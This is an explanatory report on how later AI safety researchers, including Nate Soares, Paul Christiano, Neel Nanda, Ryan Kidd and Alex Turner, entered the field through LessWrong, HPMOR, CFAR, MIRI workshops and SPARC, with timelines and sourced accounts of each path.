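# How later AI safety researchers entered the field through early rationalist blogs, fiction, meetups, fellowships and workshops

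## What were the early rationalist channels, and what counts as entering through one?

AI safety is research and organised work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. One part of it, alignment, is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Students interested in AI safety can now find courses, fellowships and employers, but almost none of these existed in 2008. Many of the people who have since led or shaped the work first encountered it through the rationalist community, a loose group that formed around blogs on clear thinking from about 2006.

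The circle grew around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky. In July 2000 he had founded a small nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in January 2013. Its original mission, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" meant, roughly, that the machine's goals would stay good for people however much it rewrote itself.

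The institute needed staff for that, and the blogs began partly as a search for colleagues. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and the human future, that the institute was short of "extremely bright programmers", and spoke of writing a book on rationality that might attract them. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he tried and failed to teach people on the list to use Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence), withdrew to do research alone, made less progress than he wanted, and then turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the research required.

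### The channels

The economist Robin Hanson started the group blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. Its other principal author, Yudkowsky, used it to publish most of the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning, science and AI that he finished in April 2009. He said openly that he wanted recruits and expected to lose most of them to other things. In an essay preserved as Read the Sequences' *Rationality*, he described turning to "the job of creating rationalists" after years of getting bogged down, and added that not all of them would care about his own project, "and that's fine".

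LessWrong followed in February 2009, or in early March according to the EA Forum. Yudkowsky seeded it with his old posts and opened it to other writers. The site temporarily banned discussion of AI, but exempted the institute's *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* because it was urgent. By the end of the year, the institute was describing LessWrong as "a key venue for SIAI recruitment", as quoted in Timelines. Activity peaked between 2011 and 2013 and then declined. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, a team under Oliver Habryka rebuilt the site in 2017, so someone who first arrived in 2019 found different managers and software than someone who arrived in 2010.

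*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, or HPMOR, is a fan fiction that Yudkowsky published in instalments from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015. In it, Harry's aunt has married a scientist, and LessWrong's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* describes Harry meeting the wizarding world with "Enlightenment ideals and the experimental spirit". It is unclear whether Yudkowsky wrote it to recruit. 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic* calls it "explicitly" a recruiting tool. But in an author's note, which a commenter copied out in 2010 under *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, Yudkowsky said he had bogged down on a book and wanted to have fun writing again. When the science journalist Horgan asked him why he wrote fiction, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky answered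 that nonfiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience. That is a teacher's motive, which is compatible with recruiting but distinct from it.

Readers also began to meet in person. The New York group, which dates from 2009, is the oldest local chapter, according to LessWrong's *Meetups & Local Communities*, and there are now chapters all over the world. Volunteers ran them without a common plan, and people came largely for friends and conversation, so if meetups led anyone into AI safety research, it was mostly as a by-product.

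The Singularity Institute's fellowships followed a summer intern programme in 2008. In the summer of 2009, the institute brought 15 LessWrong readers to a house in Santa Clara, California, and from then on it took visiting fellows on a rolling basis. Salamon (2009), in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, asked for people who were capable, aspired to rationality and cared passionately about reducing existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. Stays ran from a week to three months. The institute paid for room, board and, where necessary, airfare, but offered no stipend. Karnofsky (2011), of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took notes on how the staff explained the programme in February 2011. By then Jasen Murray was running it, and it cost about $15,000 a month. The staff said it was mostly a way to have interesting people around for a few months, and that it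 had almost paid for itself in donations. They also listed "evangelism" among the institute's activities, as groundwork for a later research team. That version of the programme ended in March 2011.

A Rationality Boot Camp succeeded it that summer and ran until August. The boot camp and some shorter "minicamps" led to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which took that name in 2012. Anna Salamon, who had worked at the institute since 2008, had volunteered to find out why people struggled to think clearly about AI risk. But CFAR's ordinary workshops taught general reasoning, to groups of around 30. It held seven in 2013 and nine in 2014, and by July 2017 it counted 909 alumni, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. Salamon did not announce that AI safety would be its focus until December 2016.

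MIRI's own workshops were narrower. The first, in November 2012, was a week on logic, probability and reflection, and three more followed by September 2013. The two organisations then combined their methods in the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which began in July 2015 and was plainly meant to find researchers. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) describes the second round as 16 days with 14 attendees, including startup founders. By the fifth, in 2019, the organisers wanted mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers "with a serious interest in making technical progress" on alignment, according to *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open*.

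The last channel was the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), for high school students, which first ran in Berkeley in August 2012. *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop* names SPARC's organisers as CFAR and two doctoral students who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt. They taught students mathematical tools for thinking about large public decisions, how to notice their own biases, and skills for working with other people. *Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) Fundraising* expresses the worry that mathematically gifted teenagers never learn to apply their analytical ability to their own lives or to the world.

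SPARC's organisers did not present the camp as a way into AI safety, but its main funder, Open Philanthropy, hoped for something closer to that. In explaining a $560,000 grant in 2018, it expressed special interest in whether students would come away more aware of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. That movement became a second large route into AI safety. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality* (2022) also cites longtermism, the view that the far future matters greatly to what people should do now, among the reasons for a further $700,000. SPARC still runs every summer, with about 30 students, and Manifund's *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026 (SPARC)* lists AI safety classes among its offerings. FABRIC, a nonprofit in Prague, now runs SPARC's European relative, which began in 2016 as EuroSPARC and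 became ESPR the next year.

### From first contact to first job

The question of which of these channels a researcher "came through" usually has more than one right answer, because entering the field happens in stages that may take years. First contact is when a person first met the community's ideas, whether or not anything came of it. Commitment is when the person decided to work on AI safety. The first job or project in the field comes after that.

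Even a keen reader can read a lot about a cause without committing to it. In the comments on *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, an 18-year-old wrote that despite having read many essays and watched many videos about existential risk, "the seriousness just never really hit my brain". Noticing that people were actually working on the problem changed this.

In an invented case, a physics student named Dora starts reading HPMOR in 2011 because a flatmate keeps talking about it. It leads her to LessWrong, where she spends a winter reading the Sequences and comes to believe that advanced AI could be very dangerous, but she stays in physics. In 2014 she goes to a CFAR workshop, stays up late on two nights talking with people who work on AI safety, and decides to switch fields. She is hired by MIRI in 2016.

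Suppose three people are counting AI safety researchers. One surveys fans of the novel about how they first met rationalist ideas, and finds Dora. Another asks researchers which writing persuaded them, and Dora names the Sequences. The third finds her on CFAR's alumni list. Each count is correct, but adding them together would count Dora three times.

The institute reported that many of its 2009 fellows had first discovered it through LessWrong, so the same person can count as having entered through both a blog and a fellowship.

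### Which people count, and on what evidence

This report includes a case if the channel existed before 2014, the person's main work in AI safety came after 2014, and there is a documented route from the channel to that work, preferably described in the person's own words. If the person's first contact with the channel came after 2014, the report gives the date.

The year is somewhat arbitrary, but it became much easier to hear about the dangers of advanced AI without having met a rationalist after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?* (Acelas, 2025) gives a rough timeline that fits this. It places Bostrom's book, the Sequences and LessWrong in a stage of conceptual groundwork before 2016. Organisations and training programmes built up over the next five years or so, and large-scale recruitment began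 in 2022.

Two of the programmes don't fit the rule neatly. The MIRI Summer Fellows Program dates from 2015, but it continued workshops that both organisations were already running, so it counts as part of that channel. ESPR is a harder case because it started in 2016 and now has its own management. It counts only as an offshoot of SPARC.

In this report, "lasting contributor" means someone who is still doing or leading AI safety work at least five years after starting it. The test is deliberately simple and does not measure the quality of the work. It also favours older channels, since nobody who started after 2021 can have passed it yet.

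Requiring a documented route introduces its own bias. Rationalists write about themselves a great deal, but a researcher who read the Sequences in 2010, never mentioned it and joined a laboratory in 2018 would be missing from the record. So would the much larger number of readers who went into other fields. Individual accounts can therefore show that a route existed and how it worked, but not how common it was. Estimating that requires surveys, which also cover selected groups.

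The most trustworthy individual accounts are posts and comments that people wrote at the time, before they knew how things would turn out. Recollections written later come next. They are often fuller, but someone who has spent ten years in a field may well remember the beginning as more decisive than it was. Interviews rank a little lower because the interviewer chooses the questions and an editor may cut the answers. Third-party reports come last. In the dispute over HPMOR, for example, an author's note from 2010 should count as better evidence of what the author had in mind than a news story from more than a decade later.

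Even so, accounts from the time need to be read with some care. Several former participants warmly praised the fellowships in the comments on Salamon's call, but they had recently been the institute's guests and were commenting on an advertisement for the next round.

### The size of the field

How much of the field a handful of entrants represents depends on the year. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, estimates that a few dozen people worked full time to reduce risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand by 2025. These counts leave out people such as academics who do some safety research alongside other work, so the true totals are presumably higher. If "a few dozen" means about 40, ten entrants from the early channels would have made up a quarter of the full-time workforce in 2017, but the same ten would be at most 1% of it in 2025.

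The intake has grown even more than the total. The institute had 15 fellows in its house in 2009, and the 2016 summer programme had 14. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, two training and support organisations, of around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026.

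## How did blog readers become AI safety researchers?

Nate Soares and Paul Christiano both wrote on LessWrong before either had a job in AI safety. Soares went on to run MIRI. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and later worked on AI safety for the US government. They used the site in different ways, and Christiano came to disagree with much of what its founder believed.

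### Nate Soares

Nate Soares introduced himself in LessWrong's thread for newcomers in July 2013, when he was a 23-year-old software engineer at Google. He had decided at fourteen to save the world. He loved computer science, and he studied economics because he thought saving the world would require it. For most of the time since he was fourteen, he had planned to redesign government. He thought existing systems were outdated and people now knew enough to build much better ones from scratch. He also thought most people who wanted progress were wasting their effort in a political tug of war. He had spent years refining these ideas and had begun to write them up.

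During those years he came across Yudkowsky's writing three times, and each time he put it down again.

In 2008 Soares found a series of essays on quantum physics on Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky was still writing the series, so Soares read what had been published and moved on. In 2010 he found HPMOR, followed its links to LessWrong and looked around a little. He caught up with the story and then forgot about it, because he had "more important things to do".

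By early 2012 he had realised, to his dismay, that although he had been good at mathematics as a child, he had memorised much of it without understanding it and could not have rederived it. He started relearning it, and wondered whether he had learned quantum mechanics the same way. The physics essays, by then on LessWrong, looked like a quick way to find out. When he began reading, they felt strongly familiar. He worked out that the new site had started with the old blog's posts, enjoyed the nostalgia and left.

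He came back to LessWrong at the end of 2012, partly by accident. His relearning had grown into a wider project of promoting clear thinking, and the site kept turning up in his searches. Around the same time, he heard that HPMOR had new chapters, which reminded him why the site felt familiar. He was not sure how these things combined to bring him back, but he finally decided to see what the site was about and "tore through the sequences".

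One reason it worked this time is what he read. In 2008 and early 2012 he had been reading about physics, and in 2010 a novel. The argument about AI was a few clicks away, but he hadn't reached it, and he wrote in 2013 that he had never considered it before. So we can learn very little from the earlier encounters about how persuasive the argument was. They suggest that someone can spend many hours reading Yudkowsky and miss the idea he cared about most.

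Judging from his account, I think he kept reading because he now had a use for the material. In 2010 he was busy with his own theory of government, and in early 2012 he wanted to check his knowledge of a single subject. By the end of that year he was studying how people reason, which is what most of the Sequences are about. He found them "extremely validating". The essays on explanations that merely name a mystery, and on how politics damages thinking, expressed much of what he had been planning to say himself. People probably take a strange argument more seriously when it comes from someone who has just expressed their own half-written ideas better than they did.

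The three false starts may also have helped a little. He listed the nostalgia among the things that drew him back, so a contact that led nowhere in 2008 had some effect four years later. He wrote down his memories of 2008 five years afterward, so the details should be treated with caution. But he wrote the introduction five months before his first MIRI workshop and could not have been fitting the story to the career that followed.

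Soares then came to Yudkowsky's argument about AI. Yudkowsky feared that an AI able to improve itself could become far more capable than people, and that it would take the future out of their hands if its goals were not good for them. Soares had taken courses in AI and had thought powerful AI was centuries away, but he wrote that he needed no convincing. He panicked because a much larger problem had eclipsed his own plan overnight, and he was careful to explain that the AI itself did not frighten him. Better government would do little good if nobody was left to govern, and he had spent years on improving government without asking whether anyone would be. He also blamed himself, since he felt that someone serious about saving the world should have noticed the problem.

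The reading therefore redirected an ambition Soares already had, but he spent several months re-examining everything he had believed. In July 2013 he was still a little shaken and still attached to his ideas about government. He felt that he had come to the field late and didn't know enough mathematics, and he was looking for a way to help beyond giving money to MIRI.

### From reader to researcher

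He studied from 11 August to 12 December 2013, for slightly under 500 hours by his own estimate. On workdays he did an hour and a half in the morning, half an hour at lunch and three or four hours in the evening, and at weekends he often did eight hours or more. He studied seven textbooks and finished five. Two were on psychology and were of little use for the research. The others covered category theory, set theory, model theory, computability and the logic of provability. When he couldn't solve an exercise, he put it aside, came back to it, and then tried restating the whole problem in his own words.

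The choice of books makes more sense given the problem MIRI was working on. The institute wanted to know how an AI could safely build a successor, or rewrite itself, which raises the same difficulty. Suppose the AI reasons in a formal system T, strong enough to do arithmetic, and acts only on what T proves. Before it builds a successor that also relies on T, it needs some assurance that whatever T proves is true. If □φ means "T proves φ", the assurance would be a proof in T of □φ → φ for every statement φ. But Löb's theorem says that if T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ. If T proved □φ → φ for every φ, it would therefore prove falsehoods such as 0 = 1. So a consistent system cannot give the assurance, at least in this direct form.

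Researchers who study "tiling agents" look for a way around this. The name comes from agents approving similar agents one after another, like tiles across a floor. Soares had spent the autumn learning the branch of logic that Löb's theorem belongs to.

MIRI invited him to the first two days of its December 2013 workshop on logic, probability and reflection (systems reasoning about their own reasoning), with the option of staying longer if they went well. Eighteen weeks before the workshop, he had been a programmer with no training in research-level logic. In the weeks leading up to it, he worried that he wouldn't know enough to be useful and would make a fool of himself. He ended up staying, checked his understanding against that of the other participants, and helped the researcher Benja Fallenstein find a result about tiling agents called Fallenstein's Monster.

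About three weeks after the workshop, MIRI made him a research associate, meaning an unpaid collaborator, and he kept his job at Google. When a LessWrong reader asked why, he replied that he donated a fair portion of his Google pay and hadn't been at this long enough to be confident that his research was worth more than his donations. He added that if MIRI began to fund new full-time researchers, he should certainly not be at the top of the list. By 1 April 2014 he was a full-time researcher at MIRI. In roughly his first year he worked on twelve papers, nine as the main author, and put together the institute's technical agenda and research guide.

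Soares became MIRI's executive director on 1 June 2015, fourteen months after going full-time. Ten days later he answered questions from effective altruists about his plans. MIRI had three people on its research team and a fourth due in August. He thought it was shorter of talent than of money, and his plans to fix this included four or five research workshops that summer and the new summer fellows programme. He judged the institute's progress partly by how many people had attended a workshop. He was now recruiting others the way MIRI had recruited him. He later became MIRI's president, and in 2025 he and Yudkowsky published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

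Most of the delay came before he encountered the argument. He took about four years to get from the physics essays to the Sequences, then about sixteen months to reach a full-time job at MIRI. He spent roughly eight of those months reading and having second thoughts, four studying, and a little under four getting from the workshop to the job.

Anyone could read the same books, but few readers would have had both the background and the free evenings to study them as Soares did. He had been programming since 2002, held degrees in computer science and economics, and had studied real analysis at university. He also had a good salary, and living with two close friends made it easier to spend a whole day on a textbook without becoming isolated. Even so, he lost some weight, noticed that he was grinding his teeth in his sleep, and judged that his work at Google had slipped from exemplary to good.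 He described his study methods partly in the hope that others would follow him, and said they involved no magic. At least one commenter was already trying.

### Paul Christiano

Christiano's beginnings are harder to reconstruct. By December 2010 he was an undergraduate mathematician posting on LessWrong. According to a short biography accompanying an interview by Ford (2014) in *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, he had been on the United States team at the 2008 International Mathematical Olympiad and took his degree in mathematics at MIT. He became interested in rationality as an undergraduate, while he was trying to choose a career and thinking about its effect on the world. This explains why a site like LessWrong would have appealed to him, but not why he chose AI.

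In *AMA*, a written question-and-answer session from spring 2021, Christiano recommended that junior researchers make one small unit of progress on their own, partly because it helps them get access to mentors. He had done this in theoretical computer science as an undergraduate, by trying to prove "little tiny theorems", and to some extent in alignment too, where he pointed to an early post as his first major attempt at a contribution. He would have expected some mentorship after that, although he didn't think much was available at the time.

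He also mentioned something he had written a year before that attempt, a side observation from his thinking about computer science that he had thought might amuse the LessWrong crowd. He was not proud of it and was unsure whether it had helped much in putting him in touch with people.

Christiano seems to have contributed to the site from early on. But his 2021 answers do not cover how he first came across the idea that AI might be dangerous, or when he decided to work on the problem. The dates of his posts are not reliable evidence of when either happened, because he may have been convinced before he wrote anything, or he may have become convinced through writing.

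By early 2012 the Singularity Institute had made Christiano a research associate, the title Soares would receive two years later. Around that time, a LessWrong reader asked why the site carried so little about strategy, meaning how the world might get through the arrival of advanced AI safely. Someone at the institute replied that its staff had spent many thousands of hours discussing this with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and with others, including Christiano, and had published almost none of it. Even if the figure was loose, someone who only read the blog was missing much of a conversation that Christiano had by then joined.

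That summer he helped organise the first SPARC camp, another route into the field. By 2014, according to Ford, he was running it with CFAR while studying for a doctorate at Berkeley, less than four years after he was posting on LessWrong as a student.

His doctorate was in the theory of computation and learning, and he had little practical experience of machine learning, the method behind modern AI, in which a program improves as it is adjusted using examples or scores. He spent some time early in graduate school teaching it to himself. When someone asked him in 2021 about his main research mistake, he said that from 2012 to 2014 he had dismissed imitation learning (training a system to copy what people do) and more or less given up on every approach that used machine learning. He recognised the problem only when he tried to write out more carefully why he thought these approaches were doomed.

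Christiano finished his doctorate in 2017 and went to OpenAI, where he worked on learning from human feedback. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can recognise one, so the technique trains AI systems using human judgments. Usually, people choose the better of two outputs from an AI system. A second model learns from these choices to predict which outputs people will prefer, and the developers then train the first system to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. The technique became a standard part of training chatbots. In *Paul Christiano*, a 2023 interview with Patel, Christiano called the method very simple compared with many others. He thought that people would have developed it at some point anyway, and that his work had mostly made it happen sooner.

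Christiano eventually ran OpenAI's language model alignment team. He left early in 2021, largely because he wanted to return to more theoretical questions, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit. By May 2024 he was describing himself as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He now heads the Alignment Research Center again and sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

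### The blog as a place to be noticed

The claim that LessWrong persuaded Soares is about as well supported as a claim of this kind can be. There is less evidence that the site brought Christiano to the institute's attention. He posted there, and the institute later took him on, but no document connects the two events, and he doubted that the early post had much effect. He was an Olympiad competitor at MIT who was interested in these questions, so the institute might have noticed him anyway.

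Soares is the clearer example of someone being noticed. While he was studying, he posted a review of each textbook as he finished it and summarised two of MIRI's research papers. He knew that these posts also showed others what he could do. In early 2014, he attributed his success partly to having "successfully signaled my competence and my drive to the right people". One reader told him they had followed his progress with growing excitement, from the training posts to his trip to the workshop.

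The institute wanted recruits from LessWrong and needed a way to pick them out from the site's thousands of readers. Anyone could claim to be passionate about AI risk, but four months of reviews on mathematical logic would have been much harder to fake, and they showed stamina as well as ability. A two-day invitation was then an easy way to check that impression.

If so, both men used the site to show what they could do. Soares arrived with an ambition but no relevant skill. The essays changed his mind about what to work on, and he then had to learn the mathematics in public. Christiano already knew the mathematics and was making small contributions as a student.

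The Sequences also affected them very differently. The essays had overturned one reader's plans for his life. Christiano, asked in 2021 whether he had got much from them, picked out *Leave a Line of Retreat*, which describes an exercise for people who are afraid of a conclusion. Before judging whether it is true, they imagine in detail how they would cope if it were. He still used this exercise fairly often. He had found a number of the other essays interesting and entertaining and, looking back, suspected that they were all a bit bombastic.

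### Did the blog fix their views?

Christiano held a title at the institute and has since disagreed with it in some detail. That makes him an obvious case to check for anyone worried that people who entered the field through Yudkowsky's blog simply absorbed his opinions and brought his assumptions with them.

*Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal 2019) lists Christiano's main differences with MIRI's researchers. Several concern how much can be inferred from the present. Christiano did not think there was good evidence for confident pessimism. Many safety problems were unsolved, but he thought this was weak evidence about how hard they were. Most people were not worried about AI, but he thought they might well become worried as it approached human level.

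Pessimists and Christiano also disagree about what evolution shows. Natural selection favoured humans who had many descendants, yet it produced humans who use contraception. Pessimists take this as a warning that training an AI towards a goal may not produce an AI that has that goal. Christiano thought the comparison proved less than this, arguing that if people deliberately tried to breed animals slightly smarter than humans, they could probably breed friendly and docile ones. The disagreement depends on whether AI developers are more like natural selection or more like a breeder who observes the animals and chooses which ones to breed.

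MIRI and Christiano also had different goals. MIRI hoped that someone could build a narrow AI that stayed under control and did not destroy the world. Christiano wanted aligned systems that could compete with unaligned ones, because he thought a safe method that needs too many resources would lose out to a dangerous method that does not. Their work fit these goals. In 2015 Soares said that even with unlimited computing power he would not know how to write a program that reliably pursued a goal as simple as making as much diamond as possible, and he wanted to resolve that confusion first. Christiano was looking for methods that laboratories could adopt.

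The longest-running disagreement is over how quickly AI might improve. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI project might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Christiano sided mostly with Hanson. He thought that earlier technological change was a good guide to what would happen, and that Yudkowsky's arguments for treating AI as a special case were mostly weak. But he also criticized Hanson, calling the basis for some of his forecasts "almost comically flimsy".

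The debate had taken place on Overcoming Bias between the blog's two main writers, so readers who entered the field through the blog had encountered opposing views there. Someone could read all of it, side with either founder, and be equally influenced by the blog.

Christiano understood Yudkowsky's view of alignment, though he disagreed with it. When he was asked in the same session whether he could state it well enough to pass for a supporter, he said he thought he could do about as well as anyone outside MIRI.

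On Filan's podcast of interviews with AI safety researchers, Christiano estimated how long it would take to go from AI that doubles what people can get done to AI that makes human labour obsolete. His best guess was between one and five years, and he said Yudkowsky would see a good chance of it taking only a month. Christiano reasoned that the cost of running a given AI system halves in about a year. This matters little today, but once AI systems can stand in for researchers, running twice as many for the same money is like having twice as many researchers. He knew that most people would find his estimate extraordinarily fast, though it was one of the slower ones among people who think about alignment.

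The strong version of the sceptic's worry is wrong, since Christiano came through the site, worked with the institute and still rejected many of its technical judgments. A weaker version still holds, because he kept the premise that advanced AI might escape human control and that people should prepare for it in advance, which an outsider would find the most striking belief he shares with Yudkowsky. The blog may also have had little chance to form his views, because he arrived with his own habits of thought from theoretical computer science. The essays did convert Soares, who stayed with the institute and later wrote a book with Yudkowsky. His case fits the idea that reading shapes people, but it fits equally well with the idea that people who already agree with an organisation are the ones who stay, and two cases are too few to distinguish these explanations.

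Christiano's opinions have kept changing. In 2021 his median estimate for when AI would have the world economy doubling every four years was 2065, with perhaps a one in four chance by 2040. In November 2026 he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, attributed his new alarm to the recent trajectory of AI capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment. It has brought him closer to MIRI's view of how urgent the danger is, some sixteen years after he began posting on LessWrong.

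## Who came in through Harry Potter fan fiction?

When Soares found HPMOR in 2010, he followed its links to LessWrong and soon forgot about the site. Neel Nanda, Ryan Kidd and Alex Turner also read the novel, and all three later worked on AI safety and credited it with introducing them to the rationalist community. None of them went straight from the novel to the research. Nanda took about seven years and nearly went into finance at the end of that time.

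### From a story to a research field

HPMOR is about magic, and a reader can finish it without coming across Yudkowsky's argument about AI. 404 Media puts its length at 660,000 words, or about 44 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. For much of that time, the reader follows a boy who tries to catch his own mistakes and wants to put the world right.

Readers could easily get from the story to the blog. Yudkowsky posted the novel on FanFiction.Net under the pen name Less Wrong, so anyone who looked up the author found LessWrong, which had the Sequences, including the argument about AI. His preface also directed readers to a separate website for the book, where he kept his author's notes.

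Turner graduated from Grinnell College in 2016 and later returned to give a talk to computer science students, with the advice he wished he had heard there, which was to read HPMOR. He thought the novel could work where a textbook might not because it lets readers practise, spending hours inside the head of someone who cares about the world and reasons carefully about how to improve it. He compared this to the college's introductory programming course, in which students write programs in a lab before they learn much theory. His psychology classes at Grinnell hadn't even made him realise that he should try to think better. Someone who commented on the talk said the novel had been a teaser for what a rationalist could do, and the Sequences had then made it concrete.

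Only about a quarter of respondents to LessWrong's reader surveys in 2012 and 2013 had read all the Sequences. In each year, about 14% chose unfriendly AI as the disaster most likely to kill over 90% of humanity before 2100, and more chose an engineered pandemic. A commenter on *2011 Survey Results* found that respondents were more likely to choose AI if they had closer ties to the site, judged by their reading of the Sequences, their time there and their score for contributions. The essays may have persuaded them, or people who already worried about AI may have stayed longer.

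### Heroic responsibility

Kidd singles out one idea from the book, which Harry calls heroic responsibility and explains to his friend Hermione. It means that a person is responsible for what happens next even if she followed the rules and someone else is officially in charge. If a pupil reports bullying to a teacher and it continues, she is still responsible even if she did her best, though ordinarily she would be considered to have done her part.

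Heroic responsibility could matter to a future AI safety researcher. A student who became worried about AI in the early 2010s had almost nobody to report the danger to, and could reasonably have assumed that it was a problem for professors. Heroic responsibility removes that excuse for doing nothing. But it doesn't help the student judge whether the danger is real, and it sets no limit on how much to do, since a person can nearly always do more.

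Turner described a similar attitude in his talk, though he did not use the phrase. He said he could not care nine million times as much about nine million starving strangers as he would about his brother, so he ignored the strength of his feelings and tried to calculate where he could do the most good. Turner learned this attitude from Harry, although it is closer to effective altruism than to Harry's speech.

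### Neel Nanda

Nanda read HPMOR at 14 and discovered LessWrong and effective altruism through it. He finished a three-year degree at Cambridge in 2020, so he probably read the novel in 2012 or 2013. He remembers becoming only "generally curious" about both communities.

At 17 or 18 he went to ESPR, where he absorbed ideas about ambition and clearer thinking and got to know people from the community in person. At Cambridge he made friends through the effective altruism group and began to wonder whether he should act on these ideas in his career. He still thought AI safety was weird and rather vague, and expected to go into finance.

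In his second year Nanda had a call with 80,000 Hours. He had been holding back until he was sure that he wanted to spend his life on AI safety, and the call persuaded him that he could just find out more. The organisation also put him in touch with people in the field, some of whom he already knew but had lacked the "agency/inspiration" to approach. His case counts slightly against the idea that HPMOR teaches initiative, since he had read it years earlier, and had also been to a camp that encouraged ambition, but still needed the introductions.

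He had planned to do a master's after his degree, but the pandemic made that unappealing. He nearly took a job at Jane Street, a trading firm, but decided that he was being too cautious and spent a year on three AI safety internships instead. He thinks the first, on theory at the Future of Humanity Institute, had more or less no impact. He doesn't rate the experiments he ran in the second, at DeepMind, highly either, but he learned real skills there and began to see AI safety as an actual career. The third was with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. He worked remotely, with an eight-hour time difference from his colleagues, and it didn't suit him.

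He then took a job at the AI company Anthropic, where Chris Olah mentored him. Olah worked on mechanistic interpretability, the effort to discover what the individual parts of a neural network compute, and Nanda found that he was well suited to it. He is now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. He started in 2020, so he meets the five-year test for a lasting contributor.

Nanda was too young to be hired at 14, which explains part of the seven-year gap, but he also hadn't committed to AI safety. As late as 2020 he could easily have gone to Jane Street, and when he describes what changed his mind, he talks mostly about people he met after reading the book.

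### Ryan Kidd

Kidd read HPMOR and LessWrong in high school. He seems to have come across the idea of very powerful AI then, but he did not expect it any time soon. He went on to study physics.

Around 2020 he came across the idea again through effective altruism. He was helping to run the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland while working on his doctorate, and his interest in catastrophes had shifted from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter. Then he read *The Precipice*, philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, which convinced him that AI was the most pressing danger and that he should work on it immediately.

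He took an introductory course on AI safety and applied unsuccessfully to two research organisations. He then joined the pilot of MATS, a programme that pairs would-be AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. In 2022 he travelled from Australia to Berkeley for a workshop called Icecone, where he met funders, researchers and many of his future colleagues. While still a participant in MATS, he sent one of its organisers a document on how he would improve the programme. The organisers invited him to join them, and he has led MATS with Christian Smith since late 2022.

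Kidd ranked HPMOR fourth among seven influences on his career, behind the university group, *The Precipice* and Icecone. He credited it with teaching him heroic responsibility, introducing him to Yudkowsky's thinking, and leading him to LessWrong and the Sequences. The ranking is his own, but the fuller story comes from a summary that an AI model wrote and a grant-maker edited. She was collecting accounts from people whose work she admired, including Nanda.

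The top three are all recent, which makes them easier to remember, and they are also the ones that changed what he did. After reading HPMOR he carried on much as before, while within about two years of reading *The Precipice* he had started a new career. Still, the novel may have influenced him, since he sent the organisers of a programme an unrequested plan for fixing it, which is roughly what Harry would have told him to do.

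### Alex Turner

Turner never said when he read HPMOR, but it was probably in 2016 or 2017, after Yudkowsky had finished it. In an early LessWrong comment, he wrote that he had given his younger brother a custom-printed set of the novel before college, as the gift he wished he'd had at that age, so he had not read it when he started at Grinnell in 2012. He also described himself in 2016 as hard-working but foolish, with none of the habits of thought he later credited to the book. By Christmas 2017 he was asking only for science books, with Harry in mind. He came to the field through the novel, as Nanda and Kidd did, but later than they did.

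In 2014, before he came across the novel, he scrolled past an article in which Elon Musk worried about extinction from AI, and rolled his eyes. He later called this a knee-jerk opinion about something he had never considered, and an easy way to waste four years.

After that Christmas, he bought several books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He had already read one of Yudkowsky's longer pieces on AI, a popular explanation on the blog Wait But Why, and various LessWrong posts about wishes that go wrong, but none of them had made him feel that he personally needed to act. Bostrom's book did, largely because it kept him thinking about the problem for a long time. He doubted it would have had that effect a year earlier, when he would have got stuck on unfamiliar words.

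Turner found little encouragement at his university, which taught nothing on AI safety, and the two professors he asked about alignment dismissed it. He planned to work through MIRI's reading list in his free time during his doctorate, much as Soares had done, and he too reviewed the textbooks publicly as he went. The books covered set theory, linear algebra, statistics and analysis, and included a standard introduction to AI. He also suggested that LessWrong readers form small groups and check each other's progress for half an hour a week, because people who wanted to help kept arriving, finding it hard and leaving.

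When Turner spoke at Grinnell, he was finishing a dissertation on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. He is now a research scientist on Google DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team and says he no longer uses LessWrong much.

### How long it took

| | Read HPMOR | First AI safety work or study | Gap | Main steps between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | About 2012–13, aged 14 | Internship, 2020 | About 7 years | ESPR, university group, 80,000 Hours |
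| Kidd | In high school, 2010 or later | MATS pilot, by 2022 | Roughly 5 to 12 years | University group, *The Precipice*, introductory course |
| Turner | Probably 2016–17 | Textbook study, 2018 | 1 or 2 years | LessWrong, *Superintelligence* |

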